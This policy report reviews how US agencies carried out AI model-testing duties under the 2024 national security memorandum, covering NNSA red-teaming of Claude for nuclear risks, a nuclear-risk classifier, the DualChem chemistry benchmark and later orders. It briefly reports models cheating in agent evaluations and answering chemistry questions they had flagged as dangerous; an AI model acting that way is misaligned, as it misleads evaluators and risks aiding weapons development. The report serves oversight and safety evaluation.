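The first model was Claude 3 Sonnet, which NNSA staff red-teamed to find out whether people could misuse it for purposes such as developing nuclear weapons. Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare Claude for government use, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, which first reported the project in November 2024.

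The pilot project with Anthropic was due to run through February 2025, which gave NNSA time to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model Anthropic released in June 2024. Axios first reported that the pilot had been extended to February, then corrected this to say that it ran until then, so there is no evidence that the memorandum prolonged it.

Anthropic did not disclose the findings because they were sensitive, but it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organizations. Wendin Smith, the NNSA associate administrator for counterterrorism and counterproliferation, commented on the project in a statement to Axios, so the evidence that the tests took place does not come only from Anthropic.

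Axios also noted that the project might not survive the change of administration, but cooperation continued. In February 2025, Anthropic joined the Department of Energy's "1,000 Scientist AI Jam", where scientists from several national laboratories planned to try Claude 3.7 Sonnet on research problems and national security applications in the week of its release. Anthropic presented the event as going beyond its earlier security testing, so it is weak evidence of a nuclear risk evaluation.

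Anthropic later wrote that NNSA staff had red-teamed Claude models for a year before the two sides began working on safeguards. Counting from April 2024, the red-teaming would have lasted until about April 2025, when the Department of Energy's first evaluation was due.

### The nuclear-risk classifier

The safeguard that came out of this work was a classifier, an AI system that sorts content into categories. Anthropic announced it in August 2025. It works much like a spam filter, labeling conversations about nuclear topics as either concerning or harmless. Anthropic and NNSA developed it in four steps:

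1. NNSA used what it had learned from red-teaming to draw up a list of nuclear risk indicators. These were signs that a conversation might be about developing weapons and not about energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with Anthropic.
2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier that could label conversations in real time.
3. Anthropic used example prompts from NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones, some concerning and some harmless, and ran them through the classifier.
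4. NNSA checked whether the results matched the correct labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier, and they repeated the cycle.

The artificial prompts solved a problem for both sides, because NNSA could not share classified information and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 prompts.

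In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged no harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* at first described the 5.2% of concerning prompts that the classifier missed as harmless conversations wrongly flagged.

These figures also reveal the approximate make-up of the test set. All the errors were missed concerning prompts, so:

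share of prompts that were concerning = 3.8% ÷ 5.2% ≈ 73%

In a set of 300, that would be about 220 concerning prompts and 80 harmless ones. Eighty is too few to show that false alarms are very rare. A classifier that wrongly flags 3.7% of harmless prompts on average would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 80 (0.963<sup>80</sup> ≈ 0.05).

Even a low rate of false alarms matters because most people who ask about nuclear topics have innocent reasons. If 100 out of 100,000 nuclear conversations were concerning and the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the rest (both numbers are invented), it would catch about 95 concerning conversations and flag 999 harmless ones. More than nine in ten of its warnings would be false. The 96.2% accuracy comes from a test set in which nearly three-quarters of the prompts were concerning, so it is a poor guide to how many warnings would be correct in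 ordinary use.

The classifier did raise false alarms once Anthropic began running it on a portion of Claude's traffic. When events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught test queries from members of Anthropic's red team who did not know it was running. Anthropic said the classifier worked well on real conversations but gave no accuracy figures for them.

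Energy's task was to test models rather than monitor their users, so the classifier does not count towards it. The classifier is still useful evidence about the testing, because NNSA based the list of indicators on what its red team had learned.

### Which Energy tasks this work satisfied

The White House described the Energy Department's testing capability in some detail. The table compares its main parts and the conditions for the first evaluation with the public evidence.

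| Requirement | Public evidence | Shown? |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities for classified and unclassified tests, including tests with secret nuclear weapons data | NNSA tested Claude in a top-secret environment | Classified tests only; use of weapons data unknown |
| Automated tests, updated regularly | Energy's budget request refers to a repeatable framework | Suggested |
| An interface for human red-teaming | NNSA staff red-teamed Claude for a year | Red-teaming, though not a purpose-built interface |
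| Ways to move government, open and proprietary models into the facilities | Claude and OpenAI models ran in classified settings | Proprietary models only |
| First evaluation of a frontier model by 22 April 2025 | NNSA's pilot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet was due to run through February | Testing, but not completion |
| Evaluation finished within 30 days of receiving the model | None | No |
| Tests with and, where appropriate, without the model's original settings | Red-teaming, with no details of any modifications | No |

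The best official evidence of a lasting capability is a budget document, the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025), in which NNSA sought money to "maintain" a repeatable framework for assessing how AI could advance an adversary's nuclear capability. The word "maintain" implies that some version of the framework probably existed by mid-2025, but the document does not show that it was ready by 21 February.

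NNSA also listed as a priority "timely evaluations" of frontier models' nuclear and radiological "knowledge, capabilities, and implications". A Trump administration budget request repeated this wording from the memorandum. The same priority appears in the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, where NNSA proposed to "advance" the framework.

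The program responsible for this work, Nuclear Threat Science, received $148.0 million in fiscal year 2025. The Department of Energy requested $190.5 million for 2026, but Congress kept the amount at $148.0 million. The department then requested $200.1 million for 2027. The program also funds other work, such as experiments on nuclear materials, so these totals do not show how much NNSA spent on testing AI.

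There is also evidence that the Energy Department could bring in models from more than one company. NNSA (2025) announced in August 2025 that OpenAI's reasoning models were running on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that had moved to a classified network earlier that year. The laboratory was using the models for national security research rather than risk testing, but this required some of the same arrangements for getting a company's model into a secure facility.

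The Department of Energy only had to "seek to develop" its capability. Its work with Anthropic was a serious attempt that began ten months before the deadline, so the task counts as done. It would count as "partly done" under the NSA's stricter instruction to "develop" the capability, because there is no direct public evidence of several required parts.

It is harder to judge whether Energy completed the first evaluation. The test of Claude 3 Sonnet began too early to count under a strict reading of the memorandum, but the pilot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet was due to continue for four months after the signing. That model was still close to the frontier in late 2024, when it solved as many of US AISI's cyber challenges as OpenAI's o1-preview. However, the memorandum required Energy to "complete" an evaluation, and neither the Axios report nor Anthropic's later accounts give a completion date.

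The date NNSA received Claude 3.5 Sonnet is not public, so it is unclear whether NNSA met the 30-day limit. If it already had the model in mid-November and needed until the end of February to evaluate it, the work took more than three months. But the limit applied to "initial evaluations", so NNSA could have finished a first set of tests within 30 days and spent the remaining time on further red-teaming. It could also have met the limit with another model that it received before the April deadline.

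The memorandum also called for tests of the unmodified model and, where appropriate, of versions with fine-tuning or other changes that might improve performance. Fine-tuning, which is extra training on selected examples, can remove a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests or add specialist knowledge, so these tests help show what someone who stole the model could do with it. Testing only the unmodified model mainly shows what a customer could do. The public accounts of the pilot do not mention fine-tuning.

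The public evidence therefore shows only that the first evaluation was partly done. NNSA was testing a suitable model in the right period, but there is no public proof that it finished on time or ran every required kind of test.

### Sharing results within 30 days

Agencies had to share their test results with US AISI within 30 days of finishing each evaluation. If NNSA finished its pilot at the end of February 2025, its results were due by 30 March.

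The rule had two weaknesses. An agency could delay the start of the 30 days by red-teaming a model for months without declaring the evaluation complete. Protections for classified information also took precedence over the rule, so NNSA might have had to limit what it shared, or share it only with US AISI staff who had the right security clearances.

US AISI and the Department of Energy could have exchanged results through the TRAINS Taskforce, but public accounts of the taskforce and of the Anthropic pilot do not mention an exchange. The rule therefore has no public result for NNSA or the NSA.

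### The order to stop using Anthropic's technology

On 27 February 2026, Trump ordered every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology" (Fortune, 2026). The order followed a dispute over Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Trump allowed a six-month phase-out for agencies "like the Department of War", his administration's name for the Department of Defense. It was unclear whether the Department of Energy qualified for the phase-out.

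The Department of Energy was already using Claude for much more than risk testing. Claude was available across Lawrence Livermore, which has nearly 10,000 employees, and at Lawrence Berkeley, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026).

A week after the order, an NNSA spokesperson said that Energy was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology" (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). It is unclear from the statement whether the nuclear testing had stopped. Energy could have argued that checking a commercial model for dangerous knowledge differs from using it for government work. But Trump had also written that the government would "not do business with them again", and testing Claude in a classified facility depended on Anthropic's cooperation.

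The review's outcome for the testing remains unclear. The order came ten months after the Energy Department's first evaluation was due, so it cannot explain any failure to meet that deadline. The classifier was less vulnerable to disruption because Anthropic ran it on its own traffic and could keep doing so without the government, although Anthropic might no longer receive updated risk indicators from NNSA.

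## Chemical and biological risks and the reports to the President

Tests of AI models for nuclear risks were already under way when Biden signed the memorandum. For chemical and biological risks, section 3.3(g) ordered preparations for classified tests. The Department of Energy, DHS and US AISI had until 22 May 2025 to write a roadmap for the tests, and Energy had until 21 July to set up a pilot project able to run them. Neither task has a public result. CAISI was assessing models for chemical and biological risks by March 2026, but NIST's accounts of that work do not mention a roadmap.

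Two reports to the President were also due on 21 July 2025, one from US AISI on its safety assessments and one from the Department of Energy on its nuclear evaluations. Both were private, and NIST's and NNSA's publications about their testing do not show whether the President received them.

The table sets out what would complete each dated task in section 3.3(g) and where outsiders could expect to see evidence of it.

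| Task | Due | What would complete it | Likeliest public trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadmap for classified tests | 22 May 2025 | A joint plan, shared with the National Security Advisor | Testimony or an agency statement, since the plan itself is probably secret |
| Pilot project for classified tests | 21 July 2025 | A project with the experts and facilities to run them | Energy's budget requests or a laboratory's announcement |
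| Meeting on scientific publishing | 22 April 2025 | A real attempt to bring institutions and publishers together | A National Science Foundation (NSF) notice or new journal policies |
| Computing and AI for biosecurity | 21 June 2025 | Support for five kinds of work, where appropriate | Grants, software or budget requests |
| Guidance on computer-based research | 17 April 2026 | Finished guidance | The White House science office's publications |

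### Tests that could look like a weapons program

The White House listed four matters for the roadmap to consider: which tests to run and in what order, how to protect secret information, how to keep the methods going over time, and how to ensure that the tests were "not misconstrued as offensive capability development".

The memorandum gives no reason for that requirement, but international law may be the reason. The United States is a party to the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which ban the development of these weapons but allow research on protection against them. If a government laboratory asked a model how to make a pathogen more dangerous and then checked whether the answer would work, another country could reasonably suspect the first stage of a weapons program, even if the purpose was defensive. Secrecy would increase that suspicion, and the Biological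 Weapons Convention has no inspectors who could establish the work's purpose.

Cyber testing raises less of this problem. No similar treaty bans cyberweapons, and the United States openly conducts offensive cyber operations.

Cyber tests are also easier to score. In the capture-the-flag challenges, an agent proved it had succeeded by finding the hidden text, and testers could delete the virtual computer afterwards. Testers have no equally quick and harmless way to prove that a model's instructions would produce a weapon. They can substitute a harmless organism, as US AISI suggested in its draft guidance, but they then have to judge how well the result carries over to a dangerous one. A written test avoids the laboratory but needs an answer key, and a key to detailed questions about weapons would be a target for theft.

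### The roadmap

The Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024), published the day after the signing, says the department would lead on nuclear testing but only "coordinate across the U.S. government" on chemical and biological assessments. The department's undated web page *AI* has almost the same sentence in the present tense. The page is weak evidence that any work was done, because the department may have reused the earlier text.

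Better evidence comes from CAISI. NIST reported in March 2026 slides that the center coordinated other agencies and assessed models for dangerous capabilities "in cyber, chemical, and biological domains". One goal of the TRAINS Taskforce was to pass findings to national security agencies. On 5 May 2026, NIST said that CAISI's agreements with developers "support testing in classified environments" and that developers often supplied models with reduced or no safeguards.

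By the spring of 2026, the government was running chemical and biological assessments and had agreements that allowed classified testing. It may well have run some of those assessments as classified tests, but NIST did not say so. A program involving several agencies needs some sort of plan, so a roadmap is more plausible, but this does not show that one existed or that it covered the four matters on the White House's list.

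DHS had a related duty, with no deadline, to advise on whether proposed classified tests were feasible, help interpret the results and suggest ways to reduce the risks. Its help with the biology tests of o1 shows it could provide this kind of support, although the published tests were unclassified.

### The pilot project

A pilot project needs staff and secure facilities, and NNSA once had a budget line that might have paid for them. The Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development Appropriations for Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation* shows $20 million for an NNSA Bioassurance Program in fiscal year 2023, nothing in 2024 and no request for 2025. Fiscal year 2025 began before Biden signed the memorandum, so the missing request was not a decision about the pilot.

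The Department of Energy did not revive the bioassurance program in its 2026 budget request, the first after the memorandum. The request listed six programs under Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation, and bioassurance was not one of them. It was also not among the main programs in the department's 2027 request.

The model evaluations in both requests were nuclear and radiological. In both, NNSA also described its Nuclear Threat Science program as its lead for understanding how AI changes the threat from weapons of mass destruction. That term normally includes chemical and biological weapons, so it could mislead a reader looking for the pilot.

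This is only moderate evidence that the pilot was never set up. The White House assigned it to the Department of Energy as a whole, so another office could have paid for it, or a national laboratory could have started it with existing money. NNSA had already tested Claude in a top-secret environment, and a small pilot might have used the same facilities. But "shall establish" required the project to exist by the deadline, and nobody has publicly identified one.

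### The wider biosecurity tasks

The memorandum required NSF to "seek to convene" research institutions and scientific publishers to develop voluntary practices for publishing biological and chemical models, data sets and methods that someone could misuse. Publishing them lets other scientists check and build on the work, but a release is hard to undo.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Summary of Biosecurity Provisions in the October 2024 National Security Memorandum* (2024) shortened NSF's task to "convene", which makes it sound firmer than it was. NSF could have complied by sending invitations, even if everyone declined. Any standards from a meeting would have to be public for authors and editors to follow them. NIST's and Energy's documents on model testing do not cover NSF's work, so they do not show whether the meeting took place.

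The computing task applied to five named agencies and to any others developing AI systems trained largely on biological and chemical data. They had to support work that included:

- tools for screening chemical and biological research done by computer
- algorithms that check orders for synthetic DNA and RNA for dangerous sequences
- secure software for new biotechnologies
- screening of orders sent to cloud labs and biofoundries, which run experiments for remote customers or with heavy automation
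- ways to reduce the harm from an attack, such as medical countermeasures

The memorandum required the agencies to support these efforts only "as appropriate" and set no minimum funding or number of projects. An agency already paying for DNA screening could arguably have counted that program and done nothing new. It would therefore be hard to show from a grant for such work that the memorandum had changed anything, and almost as hard to prove that an agency had failed to comply.

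The guidance on computer-based research had the longest deadline, 540 days. The White House science office, National Security Council staff and the pandemic office had to write it, drawing on the government's existing policy for overseeing dangerous pathogen research. In an executive order of 5 May 2025 on the safety of biological research, Trump directed the science office to revise or replace that policy and the framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA.

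The order dealt with a related subject but did not carry out the task, although a revised policy could have included advice on computer-based research. It also gave officials a reason to wait, because guidance based on the old policy might soon have been out of date. Even guidance finished on time might not have lasted, because on 5 June 2026, 49 days after the deadline, the White House rescinded the memorandum "and associated guidance", which could have included it.

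The memorandum also required agencies that release their own biological or chemical AI models to the public to adopt US AISI's safety guidance once it was published. This requirement probably never took effect. US AISI published only drafts, so an agency could reasonably argue that the duty had not begun.

### Later policy and the DualChem benchmark

The Trump administration released its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, two days after the pilot was due. NIST quoted the plan's recommendation to "build, maintain, and update as necessary national security-related AI evaluations" and presented CAISI's chemical and biological assessments under it, without mentioning the memorandum. The plan gave CAISI a new reason to do similar work, but it did not replace the memorandum's tasks, which remained in force for another ten months. The recommendation NIST quoted does not call for a roadmap or a classified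 pilot.

Policy from June 2026 was more specific about cyber risks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes an executive order, EO 14409, that set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. Developers who take part may have to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to selected partners. The federation describes no chemical or biological equivalent.

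The public text of the memorandum that replaced NSM-25 contains no chemical and biological task either. The White House ordered standard testing methods there, but for AI used in national security work. It also ordered a classified annex within 90 days, which could contain such a task.

The closest public product is DualChem, an unclassified chemistry benchmark that the company Scale AI released on 28 October 2026. Scale AI developed it with CAISI, which had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) by the time of the release. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the two had announced their partnership in February 2025, and the government chose chemistry as the subject. Chemical weapons had been the clearest gap in the published pre-release tests.

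DualChem has 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis procedures. The questions could come from either a legitimate chemist or someone planning harm, unlike the openly harmful requests in earlier benchmarks. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically answered about half the questions correctly. The best scored about 67%.

More worryingly, models usually answered even when they had identified a question as potentially dangerous. Scale's researchers expected more refusals when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

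An accuracy of 67% does not show how much a novice could achieve with a model's help. Measuring that requires an uplift study. Scale kept the questions private so that developers could not train models on them, which makes the scores more trustworthy but harder for outsiders to check.

DualChem resembles the classified tests that the roadmap was supposed to plan, and agencies could use it to decide which models need closer study. But it does not complete either task, because a company built it, the announcement does not describe any classified testing, and it appeared nearly five months after the memorandum ended.

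### The two reports to the President

The reports had similar contents but different scopes.

| | US AISI's report | Energy's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | Safety assessments of frontier models that US AISI had run or received from others | Each nuclear and radiological evaluation from the previous 12 months |
| Action needed | Whether US AISI thought any problem needed fixing, and how well the fixes worked | Whether any problem needed correcting, including steps to protect secret nuclear weapons data |
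| Methods | Whether the scientific tools were adequate | The same |
| Recipients | The President, through the National Security Advisor, and other agencies as appropriate | The President, through the National Security Advisor |

For its report, US AISI could draw on its tests of the upgraded Sonnet, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and on anything other agencies had shared. Energy could draw on the Claude pilot that Axios had reported, because Energy's 12-month window went back to July 2024.

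US AISI's report to the President would have gone further than the joint reports, which contained no conclusions about safety. US AISI had to state whether each problem it found needed fixing and whether any fix had worked.

A report like this could be mentioned in congressional testimony, an audit or an agency's budget request, but there is no mention of one in the official documents on this testing. In its slides, NIST mentioned sharing results with developers and other agencies, but not a report to the President. NNSA's budget descriptions of its AI work cover evaluations but not an annual assessment. GAO, the audit agency of Congress, identified 94 federal AI requirements that were government-wide or had government-wide implications as of July 2025. That list could easily omit a report required from a single office, and GAO described the requirements without checking whether each agency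 met them.

The memorandum required new reports at least once a year. Agencies that sent their first reports on 21 July 2025 would have had to send the next ones by 21 July 2026, but the memorandum ended 46 days before that date. A second report from CAISI would have had much more to cover, since NIST said the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models.

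## How the change of administration affected the remaining work

The memorandum was in force for 589 days, and Trump was President for the last 501 of them. During that time, the Department of Commerce renamed US AISI and centered its mission on national security, but the office kept testing unreleased models and signed agreements with more developers. The change of administration is a plausible reason for the missing guidance for developers, but it explains less about the other unfinished tasks.

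### The memorandum's legal status

Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which ordered a review of actions taken under the revoked order. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) attributes the revocation to Executive Order 14179, but Trump had already revoked Biden's order when he signed it.

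The memorandum remained in effect because it was a separate presidential directive. Section 4.8 of the 2023 order had only called for a draft. Once Biden signed the memorandum, its instructions bound the agencies directly, whatever happened to the order.

The review could have covered the memorandum, since the order had required it. But agencies can withdraw only their own policies, and only a President can rescind a presidential memorandum. Shaw (2025) explained in *The National Security Memo on AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, that Trump could do so at any time without asking Congress. Shaw thought the testing provisions might survive because they placed no mandatory obligations on companies, but warned that a push for deregulation could end the whole memorandum. The provisions lasted another 16 months, then ended along with the rest of the memorandum.

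Shaw also described a less visible option, in which the President informally tells agency heads to stop or change their work before issuing a formal policy. That would have left the memorandum in force but its tasks undone. No such instruction is publicly known, but one could easily have stayed private.

The clearest official statement of the 2024 memorandum's status is Section 3(f) of National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which "rescinds and replaces" it. This would have been unnecessary if the memorandum had already lapsed. A month before NSPM-11 was issued, NIST cited the Secretary of Commerce's directives and Trump's AI Action Plan to explain the renegotiated testing agreements, but did not mention the memorandum.

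Revoking the 2023 order directly affected testing by ending its requirement that companies report their training plans and red-teaming results. As a result, the government relied more heavily on voluntary cooperation.

### From US AISI to CAISI

Elizabeth Kelly left as director of US AISI in February 2025, more than two months before the institute's first deadlines. Press reports that month described plans to dismiss hundreds of recently hired NIST staff. US AISI was especially vulnerable to such cuts because it was little more than a year old, but it is unclear how many people it lost. The center had another new director, Chris Fall, by May 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

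Observers interpreted the June 2025 name change differently. SSTI, a nonprofit that follows technology policy, reported that Commerce had also adjusted the office's priorities. A statement in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* described the change as a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

The office changed its name again, to CAISSI, after Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The table compares the role the memorandum gave US AISI with the mission stated in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

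| Topic | Section 3.3(c) of the memorandum | The center's published mission |
|---|---|---|
| Relations with industry | Main government contact for developers | The same |
| Testing | Voluntary tests before and after release | Voluntary agreements and unclassified evaluations, with no mention of when they take place |
| Aim | "Safety, security, and trustworthiness" | Security, national security and American competitiveness |
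| Risks | Cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and system autonomy | "Demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
| Foreign models | – | Evaluations of adversaries' systems, including for backdoors |
| Regulation abroad | – | Guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology |

The center therefore kept most of its testing role but took on a more competitive purpose. The main loss is that system autonomy, which the 2024 tests had covered only indirectly, is no longer a named priority. The center can still test for it, because the words "such as" introduce the named priorities as examples, and its research blog has covered models that cheat in evaluations of AI agents.

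### Testing under the new administration

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to those with Anthropic and OpenAI, for a total of five developers. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that the center would test the three companies' models in classified environments. NIST said only that the agreements "support" such testing.

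CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. That total cannot be compared with the memorandum's goal of two models, because it includes both tests before release and assessments of models already in use, and NIST did not give separate totals. Some of the models, which NIST did not name, were still unreleased, so testing before release continued after Biden left office.

The difference matters because a problem found before release can still delay the launch, while a later test mainly warns users and informs policy.

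CAISI evaluated Chinese models after their release. NIST's list of updates includes an evaluation of several DeepSeek models and an April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model. CAISI later assessed GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had released in June and August. This work fits the post-release half of section 3.3(c), but none of it would have counted towards the two-model task. CAISI had little choice about the timing, since none of its five announced agreements is with a Chinese developer.

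CAISI carried out another joint exercise with UK AISI. NIST listed it between the assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which suggests a date in mid-2026. The partnership behind the 2024 tests therefore continued, but this exercise may not have involved an unreleased model, since the joint tests of Llama 3.1 did not.

A separate agreement with the General Services Administration covers evaluation of AI systems the government is buying. The memorandum had left such testing to the agencies.

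### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Trump changed the rules with two directives in the first week of June 2026. On 2 June he signed an executive order on cybersecurity and frontier models, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026), and on 5 June he signed NSPM-11. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says the executive order was prompted by Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities.

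Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary review, which works as follows:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials. The decision depends on a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities and a threshold set by the agencies.
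3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together. They get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the government could see a model more than 30 days before the public does. A draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order added the Secretary of Commerce, through the director of NIST, to the officials to be consulted, whom the draft had left out. Commerce still went from leading the government's unclassified tests to advising on a classified process.

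The NSA's role has grown since the 2024 memorandum, which required it to build a capability for classified cyber tests but gave it no power to decide which models needed special treatment. The Federation of American Scientists objected that the NSA's director now both helps to set the standard and judges models against it, with no outside check on errors. The group suggested using federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors, while government officials would still make the final decisions. It also asked NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. Using the centers would take extra time and money, but they already have secure facilities and work with the agencies concerned.

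### What NSPM-11 requires

NSPM-11 deals mainly with the government's own use of AI. Section 5(f) gave the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA director, acting for the Secretary of Defense, 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security work. Section 4(b) ordered a plan for computing facilities within 90 days, which should include a "test range" for national security uses. Under section 4(c), agencies had 120 days to develop partnerships with willing companies to protect their most advanced technology. The partnerships could include joint red-teaming exercises.

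| | The memorandum of 2024 | Executive Order 14409 | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose of testing | Finding dangerous capabilities in commercial models | Finding advanced cyber capabilities in commercial models | Checking AI for use in national security |
| Leading agencies | US AISI, NSA and Energy | Treasury, NSA and CISA | NSA and the Director of National Intelligence |
| Role of Commerce | Ran unclassified tests | Adviser | None named |
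| Company participation | Voluntary, with no set period | Voluntary, with access for up to 30 days before release to partners | Joint exercises with willing companies |
| Main products | Tests, guidance, benchmarks and annual reports | A classified benchmark and a voluntary framework | Standard testing methods |

Neither directive's public text replaced the old tasks on nuclear evaluations, general guidance for developers or annual reports to the President. CAISI could still test for chemical and biological risks under its voluntary agreements, but after 5 June it no longer had the memorandum's presidential instruction to do so.

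Section 3(b) of NSPM-11 also bears on the interrupted relationship between NNSA and Anthropic. It directs agencies to end contracts with companies whose repeated conduct conflicts with the new policy. Crowell's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) highlighted this provision for contractors. Agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year for reasons that include "test and evaluation arrangements," so an agency could keep testing a company's models even if it had to stop using them for other work. NSPM-11 does not name Anthropic, and it is unclear whether the Energy Department has used this exception.

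### What agencies had done by December 2026

The voluntary framework was due on 1 August, and the White House had finalized it by 3 August. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies that met officials the next day. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

Outsiders cannot judge how well the framework works. The benchmark and the threshold are classified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order does not classify the framework itself, but the White House chose to share the details only with participating companies, according to three sources in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). One official argued that unclassified information does not have to be broadcast to everyone.

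Five senators wrote to the administration on 3 August to ask what standards and legal powers it would use to restrict models, the law firm Spencer Fane reported. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what the public did not know, including whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, it could rule out joint tests with UK AISI like those of the upgraded Sonnet and o1.

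The deadlines in NSPM-11 fell on 3 September and 3 October, but it is unclear whether the agencies met them. Two White House officials had to review the standard testing methods first, and agencies would publish them only "where appropriate", so finished methods could remain private.

The arrangements were also still changing in October, when the White House launched the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to carry out an accord with six frontier developers. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the task force's head, the Director of National Intelligence, may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards.

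### Whether the new review is voluntary

The order rules out any mandatory licensing or approval of new models. But on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed it, the Department of Commerce applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. It received clearance for a broad launch in July.

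The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, concluded that these steps amounted to a licensing system voluntary "in name only". FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had made much the same argument in June. Conner also wrote the Center's analysis, so his two articles should not count as separate support.

The government imposed the export controls under a different legal power, and the Center for American Progress accepted that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Still, a company that had just seen a competitor lose access to its market would have had a strong reason to agree to a government request. US AISI had no comparable leverage when it asked for access to o1 in 2024. The new arrangement may give the government more reliable access to models, but a company's agreement is now weaker evidence that it took part freely.

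### The White House's reasons and its critics

The White House's *Fact Sheet* on NSPM-11 called the 2024 memorandum an "outdated document" that burdened AI use with "ideological mandates" and encouraged dangerous dependence on single vendors. NSPM-11 blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed adoption.

These reasons have little to do with the testing tasks. The complaint about ideology probably refers to the provisions on discrimination and bias, which the memorandum's framework treated as one of nine main categories of risk. Shaw had predicted that Trump would object to those provisions, and noted that Trump could easily remove them without changing the rest. Dependence on one vendor was a real concern after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, but the fact sheet does not identify anything in the memorandum that caused that dependence. The complaint about bureaucracy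 is the most relevant, since the memorandum did require many plans and reports.

Critics also focused mostly on other parts of NSPM-11. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argued that it only "pays lip service" to civil liberties and constitutional rights. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described a shift in priority from governance to speed. That description fits the public text on military and intelligence use, but it fits the testing of commercial models less well because the order signed three days earlier had expanded the government's role in reviewing those models for cyber risks.

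### Whether the transition caused the unfinished tasks

Every testing deadline fell after the handover, so there are no earlier ones to show how well agencies would have done without a change of administration. The best available check is to compare what happened with what one would expect from each possible cause.

Tight deadlines would delay products but would not stop agencies from eventually finishing them. US AISI took about six months to move from the first draft of its guidance for developers to the second. That left only a few weeks after the comment period to finish the final version, so it could easily have missed the April 2025 deadline under any President. But the memorandum stayed in force for another 13 months, and no final version appeared. A tight deadline better explains what happened with the benchmarks, where CAISI produced a related draft nine months late.

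**A shortage of staff** would reduce the office's output generally. The loss of its director and the threat of cuts may well have slowed US AISI in the spring of 2025. By the spring of 2026, however, the center had completed dozens of evaluations and published three other documents in the same series as the guidance. It probably had enough people to finish the guidance, which was already in its second draft, if that had been a priority.

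Lack of access to models, which developers provided voluntarily, explains little of the unfinished work. It would mainly have held back tests of unreleased models, but those tests are among the best-documented work under the memorandum, and developers were still cooperating in 2026. Finishing the guidance didn't require access to unreleased models. Lack of access could have contributed to gaps in the classified tests, since companies had to supply models in a form that secure facilities could use.

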